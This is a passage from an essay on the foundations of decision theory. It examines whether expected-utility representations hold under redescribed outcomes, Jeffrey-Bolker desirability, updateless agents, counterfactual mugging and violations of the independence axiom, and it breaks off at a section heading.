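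But anyone with cyclical preferences could do the same, and transitivity would then rule nothing out. Broome suggests two remedies. We could count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, or we could allow any distinction but require indifference between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Either rule would let the mother distinguish a fair toss from an outright gift, since fairness is a good reason for a preference. Either would also block Shah's construction, because the fact that a robot's policy prescribes a twitch is no reason to prefer twitching. Whether Maurice's preferences are rational depends on whether it makes sense for him to worry about being a coward.

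Broome's rules conflict with the view, inspired by David Hume, that no preference is irrational in itself and only combinations of preferences can be. Broome concludes that people who hold this view must give it up or accept that rationality doesn't limit anyone's practical preferences at all. His rules also create a problem for the idea that utility summarises choice, because an observer who follows them must know what it is rational to care about before counting the outcomes, and can't learn this from the agent's choices.

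The philosopher James Dreier tried to avoid judging which preferences are reasonable. He proposed asking Maurice to compare mountaineering with staying at home after turning down only Rome. Maurice can never face this choice, because if mountaineering is available, staying at home means turning it down. But if he would prefer staying at home in this imaginary comparison, he cares about what he turns down, and the redescription is legitimate.

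Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she chooses mountaineering over staying at home. She loves Rome even more, but gets homesick there if she knows she could have stayed at home. She would choose mountaineering over either kind of staying at home, so she fails Dreier's test, although her reasons seem just as good as Maurice's. Dreier could also ask her about two kinds of visit to Rome, but then people would have to compare every option in every possible context before they could claim to be consistent.

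Mamou answers that decision theory assumes a description that includes whatever matters to the agent, but doesn't provide a way to find one. Someone who thinks that only combinations of preferences can be irrational can therefore reject a redescription that doesn't match how Maurice sees his options, without criticising what he wants. This seems right, but it requires a fact about how Maurice sees his options. If the only facts are his choices, nothing distinguishes an accurate redescription from one that an observer invented to save the theory.

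### Deriving the outcomes as well

In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) let the agent's preferences determine the outcomes. They argue that real decision problems don't come with a list of states and outcomes, and that analysts usually supply one without discussion. Their agent ranks instructions such as "if the economy will be strong next year, buy shares, else buy bonds", which an analyst forms from finite lists of statements about the world and basic actions. If the ranking satisfies certain axioms, the agent maximises expected utility for some set of states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities.

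The agent's states may differ from the analyst's. For example, a patient might react differently to "nine in ten patients survive this operation" and "one in ten patients dies". An analyst who treats these statements as equivalent will find the patient inconsistent, but the patient may be maximising expected utility over states that distinguish them. Blume and colleagues warn against a theory in which rationality means "agreement with the experimenter's view of the world". They also cite a result by Konrad Grabiszewski (2016) that shows how much depends on the choice of states and outcomes. If an agent's preferences in a finite problem are complete and transitive and meet one further condition, we can always embed the problem in another where the agent maximises expected utility.

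Their method doesn't make every preference consistent, however. Consider two instructions the mother might follow:

- If the coin lands heads, give the treat to Abbie, else give it to Ben.
- If the coin lands heads, give the treat to Ben, else give it to Abbie.

However the coin lands, one instruction has the same result as giving the treat to Abbie outright, and the other has the same result as giving it to Ben outright. The expected utilities of the two instructions must therefore have the same sum as those of the two outright gifts. No choice of states and outcomes can make this true if she prefers both instructions to both gifts. An analyst could represent her preferences by making "let the coin decide" a basic action with its own outcomes. The analyst therefore still has to choose the basic actions, though no longer the outcomes.

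### Utility as a function of the physical universe

It might seem that we could avoid these problems by including everything. If utility is a function of the whole universe, no detail that matters can be missing. Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, describes a version of this view in order to argue against it. He calls it "reductive utility", and it has three parts:

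- The possible worlds that an agent has beliefs about are, more or less, the possible physical configurations of the universe.
- The agent's preferences correspond to a utility function that gives each world a number.
- This function is computable, meaning that a program can read a description of the world and calculate its utility as precisely as we like.

Demski had heard this view mainly in conversation and acknowledged that he might be attacking a straw man, but he thought that many people made at least some of its assumptions. The view implies that there are no facts about value beyond the physical facts. If someone values beauty, for instance, their utility function has to compute beauty from a list of particles.

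One objection is that agents don't start out knowing the true physics. Suppose a programmer in 1850 defined a world as an arrangement of indivisible atoms, and wrote a utility function that counts diamonds by looking for carbon atoms in a certain pattern. When physicists discovered that atoms have parts, the agent would no longer believe that any of the program's worlds were possible. It would need a new utility function, and the old one wouldn't specify which. In her review of Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy calls this an "ontological crisis" and agrees that it is a real problem. Dai's execution histories avoid a change of domain, since his agent can have preferences over programs for every possible physics, but its utility function then has to score all of them in advance.

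Demski's other objection is that some sensible preferences are not computable. Suppose you get 10 units of utility if you ever press a certain button and −10 if you never do. You can press it on any of infinitely many days. We can write a world as a string of digits, with 0 for each day you don't press the button and 1 for the day you do.

A program that reads the string can output 10 as soon as it finds a 1. But if the string contains only zeros, the program has to stop after reading some finite number of digits, say a thousand, and output a number close to −10. It would then give the same answer for a string with a thousand zeros followed by a 1, where the correct answer is 10. So no program can calculate this utility function, even though it is simple to state. Computable utility functions have to be continuous, which here means that what happens after some sufficiently distant day can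 make only a tiny difference to the utility.

A defender of reductive utility could welcome this result, because preferences like these lead to paradoxes. On any given day it seems harmless to wait until tomorrow, but someone who always waits gets the worst outcome. Demski still thinks these preferences are legitimate and a reason to give up the requirement.

One reader replied that the example uses an unnecessarily detailed domain. If utility were a function of just two outcomes, "someone presses the button" and "nobody ever does", it would be trivial to compute, and the hard part would be estimating the probability that the agent ever presses the button. Demski answered that this abandons the view he was criticising, in which utility is a function of fully described worlds. He also noted that an agent sees only whether it has pressed the button so far, so its beliefs need more than two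 possibilities.

### Desirability of propositions

Demski's alternative is Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem. The agent's desirability function, V, measures how welcome each proposition would be as news. Propositions can be about anything, including what the agent itself will do. If A and B can't both be true and their probabilities aren't both zero, then

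V(A or B) = (P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

Suppose the umbrella walker, who thinks the probability of rain is 0.6, is equally likely to take the umbrella or leave it, whether or not it rains.

| Proposition | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| I leave the umbrella and it rains | 0.3 | 0 |
| I leave the umbrella and it doesn't rain | 0.2 | 10 |
| I take the umbrella and it rains | 0.3 | 5 |
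| I take the umbrella and it doesn't rain | 0.2 | 5 |

"I leave the umbrella" is true if either of the first two propositions is true, so its desirability is (0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10)/0.5 = 4. The desirability of "I take the umbrella" is 5. These equal the expected utilities we calculated at the beginning. The rule also applies to the weather. "It rains" has a desirability of (0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 5)/0.6 = 2.5, and "it doesn't rain" has a desirability of 7.5.

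Some philosophers object to assigning probabilities to one's own acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi argued that such probabilities make no sense, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that they are meaningful and that deliberation often requires them. In the umbrella case, the size of these probabilities doesn't affect the desirability of either act. If the walker were 90% sure of taking the umbrella, the first two probabilities would be 0.06 and 0.04, and the desirability of leaving it would still be (0.06 × 0 + 0.04 × 10)/0.1 = 4.

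More importantly, an act's desirability is its value as news. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the news that you take only one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and the news that you take both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. If agents should choose the act with the highest desirability, they should take one box. Causal decision theorists object that this confuses what an act causes with what it indicates. But one can use Jeffrey's theory to describe what an agent wants and another rule to choose acts. Joyce, a causal decision theorist, defends Jeffrey's framework.

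The theory also avoids the impossible lotteries, because Jeffrey and Bolker compare outcomes by joining them with "or", whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern combine them in a lottery. "I simply give the treat to Abbie or I simply give it to Ben" is a consistent proposition, even though no lottery could produce those two outcomes. If the mother thinks the two equally likely, the proposition's desirability is halfway between 1 and 2. As Schwarz notes, however, preferences between arbitrary propositions are even further from dispositions to choose than preferences between lotteries are. Nobody can offer the mother a choice between "it rains" and "I give the treat to one child or the other". The theory also doesn't rule out wanting to twitch, so it doesn't solve Broome's problem.

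### What the ranking determines

An agent's ranking of propositions determines less in this theory than a ranking of acts does in Savage's. If P and V represent the ranking, so do P* and V*, where

P*(X) = P(X) × (c × V(X) + d) and V*(X) = (a × V(X) + b) / (c × V(X) + d).

The constants must meet three conditions: ad is greater than bc, c × V(X) + d is positive for every proposition X with positive probability, and c × V(X) + d equals 1 when X is certain. The earlier example of three worlds with two sets of probabilities is a case with a = 7.5, b = 0, c = 1/4 and d = 1/2.

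The ambiguity disappears if desirability has no upper or lower limit. Any nonzero c in the formula would then make c × V(X) + d negative for some very good or very bad proposition, giving that proposition a negative probability. So c must be zero, which makes d equal to 1. The probabilities then stay the same, and only the zero and unit of desirability remain arbitrary.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions another solution, which is to assume that the agent also has beliefs about which propositions are more probable than others. Steele and Stefánsson (2015), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, cite a proof that two probability functions of the relevant kind must be identical if they rank all propositions in the same order. In the three-world example, we would only have to ask whether the agent thinks world 3 is more probable than world 1. But someone who wants to derive beliefs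 from preferences can't use the answer, because it is a belief.

### Does the alternative solve the problems?

Demski's version of the theory doesn't require complete worlds. A world would be a proposition that settles every question, but Bolker's axioms imply that no such proposition exists, because we can always add more detail. An agent can therefore have propositions about tables and chairs before it has any about quarks. When it learns new physics, it adds propositions and keeps the old ones. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have even an approximate utility function over worlds, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about how good various propositions would be.

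The agent can also have preferences about the button without calculating the utility of an infinite string. Suppose it initially assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on day 1, 1/8 to pressing it on day 2, and so on.

| Days without pressing | Probability of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

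Each row takes only a short calculation. The agent would press the button immediately because it can see that doing so is worth 10.

Kosoy's review argues that this success depends on a convenient choice of probabilities. Suppose someone picks a computer program by tossing coins and runs it, and the button goes down on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. A computer can easily simulate this process for any number of days. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program eventually stops, and no program can calculate that number to arbitrary precision. An agent with Demski's preferences therefore couldn't calculate its expected utility here, even though it no longer evaluates whole worlds.

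Demski would rather base the theory on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The method treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market, and requires that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The agent would then estimate utility as it estimates other quantities, without an underlying utility function. Such an agent doesn't need the exact probability that a random program stops, but its estimates aren't guaranteed to approach the truth either. Demski acknowledges that if waiting had some benefit, the agent might put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it would eventually press it. He considers this a problem for anyone who builds such a system, although the agent's beliefs would be coherent.

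Kosoy also doubts that we need discontinuous utility functions. She considers them strange and poorly motivated, and points out that an agent with such a function may have no best policy. Suppose that pressing the button on day n is worth 10 − 1/n and never pressing it is worth −10. Pressing on day 1 is worth 9 and pressing on day 2 is worth 9.5, and whatever day the agent plans for, it could do better by waiting one more. Kosoy thinks theorists should understand computable utility functions properly before generalising. Demski wants to avoid ruling out preferences that people may have, and would settle for an agent whose total loss from its mistakes is bounded.

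Kosoy thinks that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory only hints at how to handle changes in physics. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms propositions, explain how observations change their desirability, and prove that the resulting agent performs well. She also thinks we can keep utility functions. An agent could define utility in terms of whatever large-scale things it cares about, and treat microscopic physics as a more detailed theory of how those things behave. Her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, develops a version of this idea. It replaces ordinary expected values with a more cautious kind, and she acknowledges drawbacks, including a restriction on what the agent can want.

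In the comments on his post, Demski replied that people aren't clear about which large-scale things they value. Someone might want beautiful things to exist even if nobody sees them, and might think about society partly as an economist and partly as a hippie. Combining these views takes philosophical work, and he saw no reason to assume that this work would ever produce a fixed list of things for utility to be a function of. Kosoy answered that people's preferences are only partly coherent, so we should expect them to change over time. He added that a mathematical theory of rational agents doesn't have to explain how someone reconciles the economist's view with the hippie's.

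## Whether an agent that never updates has grounds for a utility function

Suppose an observer watches one of Dai's updateless agents face Omega. The coin has landed heads, and the agent hands over its $100. The observer doesn't know what Omega would have done after tails, and applies the method that worked for Ann. The agent could have kept the $100 but chose to end up with nothing, so it seems to prefer having nothing.

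The agent's utility in each universe is just its balance, and it would pick up $100 from the pavement. An observer who saw it both pay Omega and pick up the money could make these choices look consistent by describing the outcome of paying as "nothing, after doing as Omega asked" and giving that a high utility. But the observer would then wrongly predict that the agent also pays when Omega offers no reward after tails.

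Romeo's observer went wrong by ignoring what Romeo believed. This observer can know everything the agent believes about the coin and still go wrong, because the mistake is about the options. The agent chose between policies, and each policy has a result in both universes. Paying leaves it with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way. If both universes have a weight of one half, its choice implies only that

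0.5 × u(0) + 0.5 × u(10,100) > u(100).

This holds for any agent that gains more utility from the next $10,000 than from the first $100. So the payment is weak evidence about the agent's utilities, but no longer evidence that the agent dislikes money.

### Varying the prize

The observer could learn more by replacing the $10,000 with a prize of $Z and finding out how large Z must be before the agent pays. An agent that maximises its average balance pays if 0.5 × (100 + Z) is more than 100, which is true whenever Z is more than 100.

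This calculation assumes that the agent scores a policy by averaging its results, but choosing policies doesn't require averaging. Buchak's theory of rational choice, for example, starts with the worst result and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function squares probabilities, an even chance counts as one quarter. Paying then scores −100 + 0.25 × (100 + Z), so the agent pays only for prizes above $300. If the prize is $250, this agent refuses to pay and one that averages pays, even though both are updateless and have the same weights and the same utility for money.

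The smallest worthwhile prize also depends on how much the agent has to begin with:

| How the agent scores a policy | Starting with $100 | Starting with $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average balance | $100 | $100 |
| Buchak's rule, with squared probabilities | $300 | $300 |
| Average square root of the balance | $300 | About $105 |
| Average logarithm of the balance | Never pays | About $111 |

The agents in the last two rows maximise expected utility, but with utility functions in which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. An observer couldn't tell the square-root agent from the one that follows Buchak's rule by looking at the first column alone, but could by looking at the second.

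An observer who knows the weights can therefore learn an updateless agent's utilities by watching it choose between policies in several problems. But if the agent expects it might face any of these problems, its answers to all of them are part of one larger policy. An agent that averages can still consider each problem separately, because its answer to one doesn't change what the others contribute to the total. Under Buchak's rule, the best answer to one problem can depend on what happens in the others, so the observer may not be measuring the same thing each time.

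### Two copies and two vaccines

Two months before he proposed updateless decision theory, Dai questioned whether expected utility could handle uncertainty about where or when one is in the world, which philosophers call indexical uncertainty. His 2009 post *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* describes a game in which someone copies you in your sleep. You and your copy wake up in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works.

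Suppose only one of the vaccines works, and you have no idea which. You and your copy reason alike, so you will both press the same button. Pressing A or B succeeds half the time, and pressing C always succeeds.

If you think you are equally likely to be the original or the copy, button C looks like a lottery with an even chance of vaccine A or vaccine B. You are indifferent between A and B, so the independence axiom implies that you should be indifferent between either of them and the lottery, even though C is clearly better.

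Dai considered two ways to describe the consequences. If a consequence is what happens to you, such as "I get vaccine A", it has no fixed utility, because its value depends on what your copy gets. If a consequence is what happens to both of you, it has a utility, but that utility is the same whether you are the original or the copy, so the probability of being the original doesn't affect the decision.

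In a comment on the post, Nesov extended the point to every kind of uncertainty, arguing that possible worlds can "trade with each other". Suppose a coin toss decides which of two agents will exist. Each can produce either one unit of what it values or three units of what the other values. If each works for itself, the expected output of what each agent values is half a unit, compared with one and a half units if each works for the other. What the existing agent should do therefore depends on what the other would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

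Some commenters were unconvinced. One said that if possible futures seem to interact, we have represented them wrongly. Another rewrote counterfactual mugging as two requests for a program that prints 0 or 1. Printing 1 loses $100 in the first request and gives an equal chance of losing $100 or gaining $10,000 in the second. These are different problems, so it is consistent to print 0 in one and 1 in the other.

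The second commenter's version helps show that paying Omega doesn't violate independence. The agent prefers $100 to nothing, and independence requires that preference to hold when we mix both with the same third lottery. But after tails, one policy yields $10,100 and the other $100. To challenge independence, we need an agent whose preference changes even though the rest of the lottery is the same for both options.

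### Alice and Bob

Scott Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Demski, gives an example of this kind. Alice and Bob are a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would move to Boston if those were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California. He would like living there much more than in either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if he gets the job. Because this plan already favors Bob so much, they also agree to go to Atlanta if he doesn't get it.

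Garrabrant's explanation is that the couple care about being fair to each other across possible worlds. One of his rules is to calculate each person's expected utility from each option, then choose the option with the highest geometric mean of those utilities. For two people with equal weight, that is the option with the highest product. Suppose Alice gives Atlanta 6 out of 10 and Boston and California 2 each, while Bob gives Atlanta 1, Boston 4 and California 10.

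| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Atlanta | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Toss a coin between Boston and Atlanta | 4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.8 | 17.6 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.8 | 8.2 | 22.96 |

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, but they prefer Atlanta when each city is mixed with an 80% chance of California. This violates independence. Like Machina's mother, they also prefer a coin toss to either certain outcome. No utility function over the three places fits these preferences.

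If Bob fails to get the job and someone then offers to switch them from Atlanta to Boston for a penny, they turn down the offer and go to Atlanta, because they still care about the worlds in which Bob got the job. The offer would exploit them if they now chose as though California had never been possible.

Garrabrant wrote in 2022 that, as far as he knew, every argument for utility assumes or implies that after an observation, an agent stops caring about the possible worlds where the observation was different. He concluded that an updateless agent, which still cares about those worlds, has no reason to accept the arguments. He later clarified that he thinks rational agents can have utility functions but don't have to. An updateless agent could instead start with a ranking of lotteries that violates independence, and choose the policy whose lottery ranks highest.

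### A single decision

Nesov raised a different objection, that the usual argument for expected utility relies on consistency among many choices. An updateless agent that picks one policy covering every possible observation makes only one choice, so it has no other choice to be consistent with. He asked where such an agent could get its utility function, and suggested that it must come from an agent that did update and faced many separate decisions. An updating agent like this might adopt an updateless policy and thereby lose its reason for having the utility function.

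Shah's construction would give the chosen policy 1 and every other policy 0, but it wouldn't provide utilities for outcomes.

One reply is to ask what the agent would choose from other menus of policies, or with other weights for the universes. Ann's utilities also depended on lotteries she would never face, but someone could offer her another lottery. If an updateless agent's policy already covers everything that could happen to it, no later offer is a new decision. Nesov pointed out that removing some of the policies just before the choice would test the agent's consistency only if it updated on their removal.

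He didn't conclude that expected utility is simply a mistake. He thinks any decision theory should include some kind of consistency between actions, and that updatelessness is incomplete too because it doesn't provide this. That seems fair, since the argument from a single decision removes one reason for having a utility function but gives no reason against having one.

### Hammond's decision trees

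The economist Peter Hammond's argument for expected utility fits Garrabrant's description well. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) restates and extends a result he published in 1988. Hammond represents decisions as finite trees. At some branching points the agent chooses, and at others chance or an unknown state of the world determines what happens next. Each point begins a smaller tree, and Hammond says that an agent who arrives there in effect faces a "fresh" decision tree.

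He then requires the agent's behaviour in every possible tree, and in every part of every tree, to be explicable as choosing the best of the consequences still available. What counts as best may depend on which consequences are available and on what is still uncertain, but not on how the agent got there. If Alice and Bob met this requirement, they would reason as follows:

1. If Bob doesn't get the job, only Atlanta and Boston remain. The couple would choose Boston from that menu, so they must choose Boston here.
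2. Their behaviour in the whole tree therefore leads to "California if possible, otherwise Boston".
3. From the start, they could have had either that result or "California if possible, otherwise Atlanta". Their behaviour must be the best choice from the start as well, so they must prefer the result with Boston.

The same reasoning applies to any two lotteries mixed with a third, so it establishes independence. Hammond proves that behaviour can meet his requirement if and only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and satisfy both independence and a version of the sure-thing principle. If we add a continuity condition and some assumptions about how preferences in different states are related, the agent maximises expected utility.

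All the chances in the trees must be above zero. Otherwise, the agent's choice at a point it had no chance of reaching would make no difference to the overall consequences, and the theory would imply that no choice is ever regrettable.

Alice and Bob reject the first step, because they don't treat the choice after bad news as a fresh problem. Hammond's proof gives them no reason to treat it as one, since the proof assumes that requirement. The proof also doesn't cover counterfactual mugging, in which the consequences after tails depend on what the agent would do after heads. In Hammond's trees, what the agent would do on one branch doesn't affect the consequences at the end of another.

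### Does the sure-thing principle need updating?

Savage's argument is harder for Garrabrant to answer, because an updateless agent's policies are already acts in Savage's sense. Each policy has a definite result in every universe.

Under the sure-thing principle, an agent comparing two policies ignores universes where they have the same result. The principle applies before the agent observes anything, and doesn't require it to learn which universe it is in or to choose again after learning this. Hammond's version instead relates preferences over a whole set of states to preferences given that only some of them remain possible.

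Alice and Bob violate Savage's version too, because their preference between two plans depends on a result that both plans share, which they should ignore. When both plans lead to California if Bob gets the job, they prefer Atlanta to Boston if he doesn't. If both plans led to Atlanta when he got the job, going to Atlanta when he didn't would score 6 × 1 = 6 and going to Boston would score 5.2 × 1.6 = 8.32, so they would prefer Boston.

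The usual reasons for the principle are less convincing for an updateless agent. One is that if you would choose f over g on learning that it will rain, and don't care which you get if it stays dry, you should choose f now. This applies to an agent that learns about the weather and then disregards the other possibility. Another reason, which Dai gives in his post on indexical uncertainty, is that only one possible world is actual, so what would have happened in the others shouldn't matter. An agent can't use this reason if its universe weights measure how much it cares about universes that all exist. For such an agent, the value of what happens in one universe can depend on what happens in another, just as a parent who wants to be fair judges what one child gets by what the other gets.

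An updateless agent may still accept Easwaran's trade-off principle, which says that a gain in one state exactly offsets an equal loss in an equally probable state. The principle also applies before any observation. An agent that finds it plausible for universes of equal weight has a reason to average their utilities that doesn't depend on updating or on making more than one choice. Alice and Bob would reject the trade-off principle for the same reason that they reject the sure-thing principle.

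Garrabrant's claim is too strong if it means that every derivation of a utility function assumes updating. Savage's postulates don't include updating, and neither does von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which is about a single ranking of lotteries. Garrabrant's narrower point, that an updateless agent lacks the most familiar reasons for accepting independence, seems right.

### The 2026 debate

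In 2026, an essay on LessWrong compared the independence axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before they discovered consistent geometries without it. The essay recommended giving up expected utility altogether, and argued mainly against the money-pump argument. Schwarz sets out a general form of that argument in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*.

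We can test the argument on an agent that follows Buchak's rule with squared probabilities. The agent values $100 for certain at 100, and an even chance of $300 or nothing at 0.25 × 300 = 75. Now suppose someone first tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets $300, and if it lands tails, the agent chooses between the $100 and the gamble.

| Plan for tails | Possible results | Value before the toss |
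|---|---|---|
| Take the $100 | $300 or $100, with equal probability | 100 + 0.25 × 200 = 150 |
| Take the gamble | $300 with probability 3/4, otherwise nothing | (9/16) × 300 = 168.75 |

Before the toss, the agent prefers to gamble if the result is tails. If it updates on tails and applies the rule again, it prefers the $100. An agent that foresees this change would pay $10 at the start to have the $100 option removed, because gambling would still be worth 158.75 after the fee. But it could have gambled without paying the $10 by turning down the $100.

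The essay originally said that an agent which predicts its own later choices and plans around them can't fall into such traps. Elliott Thornley pointed out that it can, and the author added a correction.

An updateless agent with the same rule takes the gamble after tails and keeps its $10. More generally, no series of offers it has foreseen can leave it worse off in every state than refusing them all would. Refusing them all is one of its possible policies, and Buchak's rule always gives a lower score to a policy that is worse in every state. An agent can therefore violate independence and avoid this kind of loss, as the essay claimed. The guarantee doesn't cover offers that the agent left out of its prior.

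The philosopher Edward McClennen called carrying out such a plan "resolute choice". A standard objection is that resolute agents act against what they prefer at the time. This objection applies to someone who now wants the $100 and gambles only because of an earlier plan. It is weaker against an updateless agent, which still cares about the heads outcome and so still prefers the policy of gambling.

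The essay's other main example was ergodicity economics, a theory in which agents maximise the long-run growth of their wealth. According to the essay, this violates independence because the best way to evaluate a bet depends on whether gains add up or multiply. Critics replied that an agent whose wealth multiplies maximises the expected logarithm of its final wealth, which is a case of maximising expected utility. In a later post, the author agreed that maximising growth and maximising expected utility coincide in any fixed environment.

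Dai said in the same discussion that updateless decision theory arose partly from asking what would happen without independence. One commenter denied that the theory violates independence, arguing that an updateless agent may appear to violate it when we look at one decision in isolation, but can still have a numerical utility function when it chooses policies. The essay's author accepted this, and it is true of the agents in Dai's examples, which average their utilities. But this shows only that an updateless agent can maximise expected utility, since Alice and Bob also choose policies and don't maximise it.

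### Choosing a successor

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (April 2026) argues the opposite. It describes a leader who must appoint a successor without knowing which situation the successor will face. The example supplies many possible choices, all relevant to a single appointment.

The argument makes two assumptions about the leader. The first is that it is a "consequentialist", meaning here that its choice depends only on the list of lotteries available to it. The second is that it is "reflectively stable", meaning roughly that if one of the candidates would act as the leader would in every situation, the leader gets the same overall result as it would by appointing that candidate. The post proves that a leader that satisfies both assumptions maximises expected utility.

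This rules out a taste for coin tosses. Suppose a leader always tosses a fair coin to choose between Atlanta and Boston. In the first problem, the successor will face this choice in either of two equally likely situations.

- Candidate 1 tosses a coin in both situations, so the overall chance of Atlanta is 1/2.
- Candidate 2 tosses a coin in one and chooses Boston in the other, so the chance is 1/4.

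The leader must choose the first lottery, because Candidate 1 behaves as the leader would. In the second problem, the successor is equally likely to face the same choice or to have to go to Boston.

- Candidate 1 chooses Atlanta when possible, so the overall chance of Atlanta is 1/2.
- Candidate 2 tosses a coin when possible, so the chance is 1/4.

This time Candidate 2 behaves as the leader would, so the leader must choose the second lottery. But the two lotteries are the same as before and in the same order, so a consequentialist leader must make the same choice both times. Therefore, no such leader can satisfy both assumptions.

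Alice and Bob would choose the first lottery in both problems, because their numbers give an overall chance of 1/2 a score of 10 and a chance of 1/4 a score of 9.75. In the second problem, they would want a successor who goes to Atlanta when possible, because the successor might instead have had to go to Boston. They would act differently from that successor if they only had to choose between the two cities.

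This makes them unstable by the post's definition, but it is hard to see why they should mind. They are choosing a successor who shares their goals, and they want that successor to take account of both situations, as they do. If we instead suppose that they themselves would go to Atlanta in the second problem, their behaviour depends on more than the lotteries available at the time, so they aren't consequentialists in the post's sense. Either way, the theorem assumes something that an updateless agent with a concern for fairness would deny. Its situations also exclude a predictor like Omega, because what a successor can obtain in one situation doesn't depend on what it would do in another.

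### Undominated policies

The complete class theorem is a better fit for updateless agents because it compares whole policies before any observation. A policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every universe and better in at least one. Demski explains the theorem in his 2018 post *Complete Class*, and gives a case with two universes and three policies:

| Policy | Utility in universe 1 | Utility in universe 2 |
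|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 1 |

Neither B nor C dominates A, since each does worse than A in one universe. Yet A never has the highest weighted sum. A scores 2 whatever the weights are, while B and C both score 5.5 with equal weights, and one of them scores more than that with any other weights.

The theorem resolves this by allowing the agent to choose at random. Tossing a fair coin to choose between B and C gives an expected utility of 5.5 in each universe, so this policy dominates A. The undominated policies are now B, C and their random mixtures. B maximises the weighted sum if universe 2 has at least half the weight, C does if universe 1 has at least half, and the mixtures do if the weights are equal. In general, with finitely many universes and actions, every undominated policy maximises some weighted sum of the utilities in the universes. Conversely, any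 policy that maximises a weighted sum in which every weight is positive is undominated.

This gives an updateless agent a reason to behave as if it had weights, without requiring it to discard any universe, but it doesn't determine what the weights should be. In counterfactual mugging, paying gives a utility of 0 on heads and 10,100 on tails, while refusing gives 100 on either. Neither policy dominates the other. Paying is best if the weight on tails is above 1/101, and refusing is best if it is below that. An agent that refuses is therefore also maximising a weighted sum, though not one that uses the coin's actual probabilities.

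The theorem also starts with a utility for each policy in each universe, which *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* criticises. These utilities must be cardinal, because the calculation averages 1 and 10 to get 5.5. Suppose A gave 4 in each universe instead of 2, and the agent followed Buchak's rule with squared probabilities within each universe. It would value the coin toss at 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.25 in each universe, less than the 4 from A, so it would have no reason to give up A.

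Demski suggests deriving these utilities from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms within each universe. He also sketches a way to do without some of the axioms by treating each result of a coin toss as a separate world. Independence would then follow from avoiding dominated policies. But his sketch relies on a theorem about separable preferences, which let an agent consider some parts of an outcome while ignoring the parts that don't change. Separability is very close to what Alice and Bob dispute.

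The proof also assumes that an agent can get any mixture of its policies' results by choosing between them at random. This assumption can fail when a predictor is involved. If Omega gives nothing to agents it expects to toss coins, the policy worth 5.5 in each universe isn't available, and A is undominated even though no weights favour it.

The theorem also allows the weights to change from one problem to the next. Demski notes that the mathematics is the same if we replace universes with people, so it applies to Alice and Bob. When both plans lead to California if Bob gets the job, they choose the plan that leads to Atlanta if he doesn't. Alice gains 0.8 and Bob loses 0.6, so this choice maximises a weighted sum only if Alice's weight is more than three quarters of Bob's. When both plans lead to Atlanta if he gets the job, they choose the plan that leads to Boston if he doesn't. Alice loses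 0.8 and Bob gains 0.6, so her weight must now be less than three quarters of his. Each choice maximises some weighted sum, but no single pair of weights fits both. If they made only one of these choices, as Nesov's updateless agent does, the theorem would guarantee weights that fit it, and there would be no other choice to conflict with those weights.

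## Whether per-universe utility can express self-centred preferences

In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent's utility in each universe is its balance there. This is easy to calculate because each universe contains only one agent. Suppose instead that someone copies Ann in her sleep, and the two copies wake up in rooms numbered 1 and 2 and read the numbers on their doors. Copy 1 then chooses between two histories of the universe:

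| Copy 1's choice | Copy 1 gets | Copy 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | £1 | £0 |
| Give | £0 | £2 |

If Ann cares only about herself and both copies inherit this attitude, copy 1 will keep the £1, but copy 2 would rather copy 1 gave. The copies agree about every fact in the table, and both would say "I want the money to go to me". But a per-universe utility function gives each history a single number, so it can't rank "keep" above "give" for one copy and below it for the other.

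Words such as "me", "here" and "now" are called indexicals because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. An indexical value is a preference that can't be stated without such a word. Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011) gives the example of two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but want different things because they live in different places. Dai's earlier example of two copies and two vaccines avoided the difficulty because the agent wanted at least one copy to be protected and didn't mind which.

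### Worlds with a person marked in them

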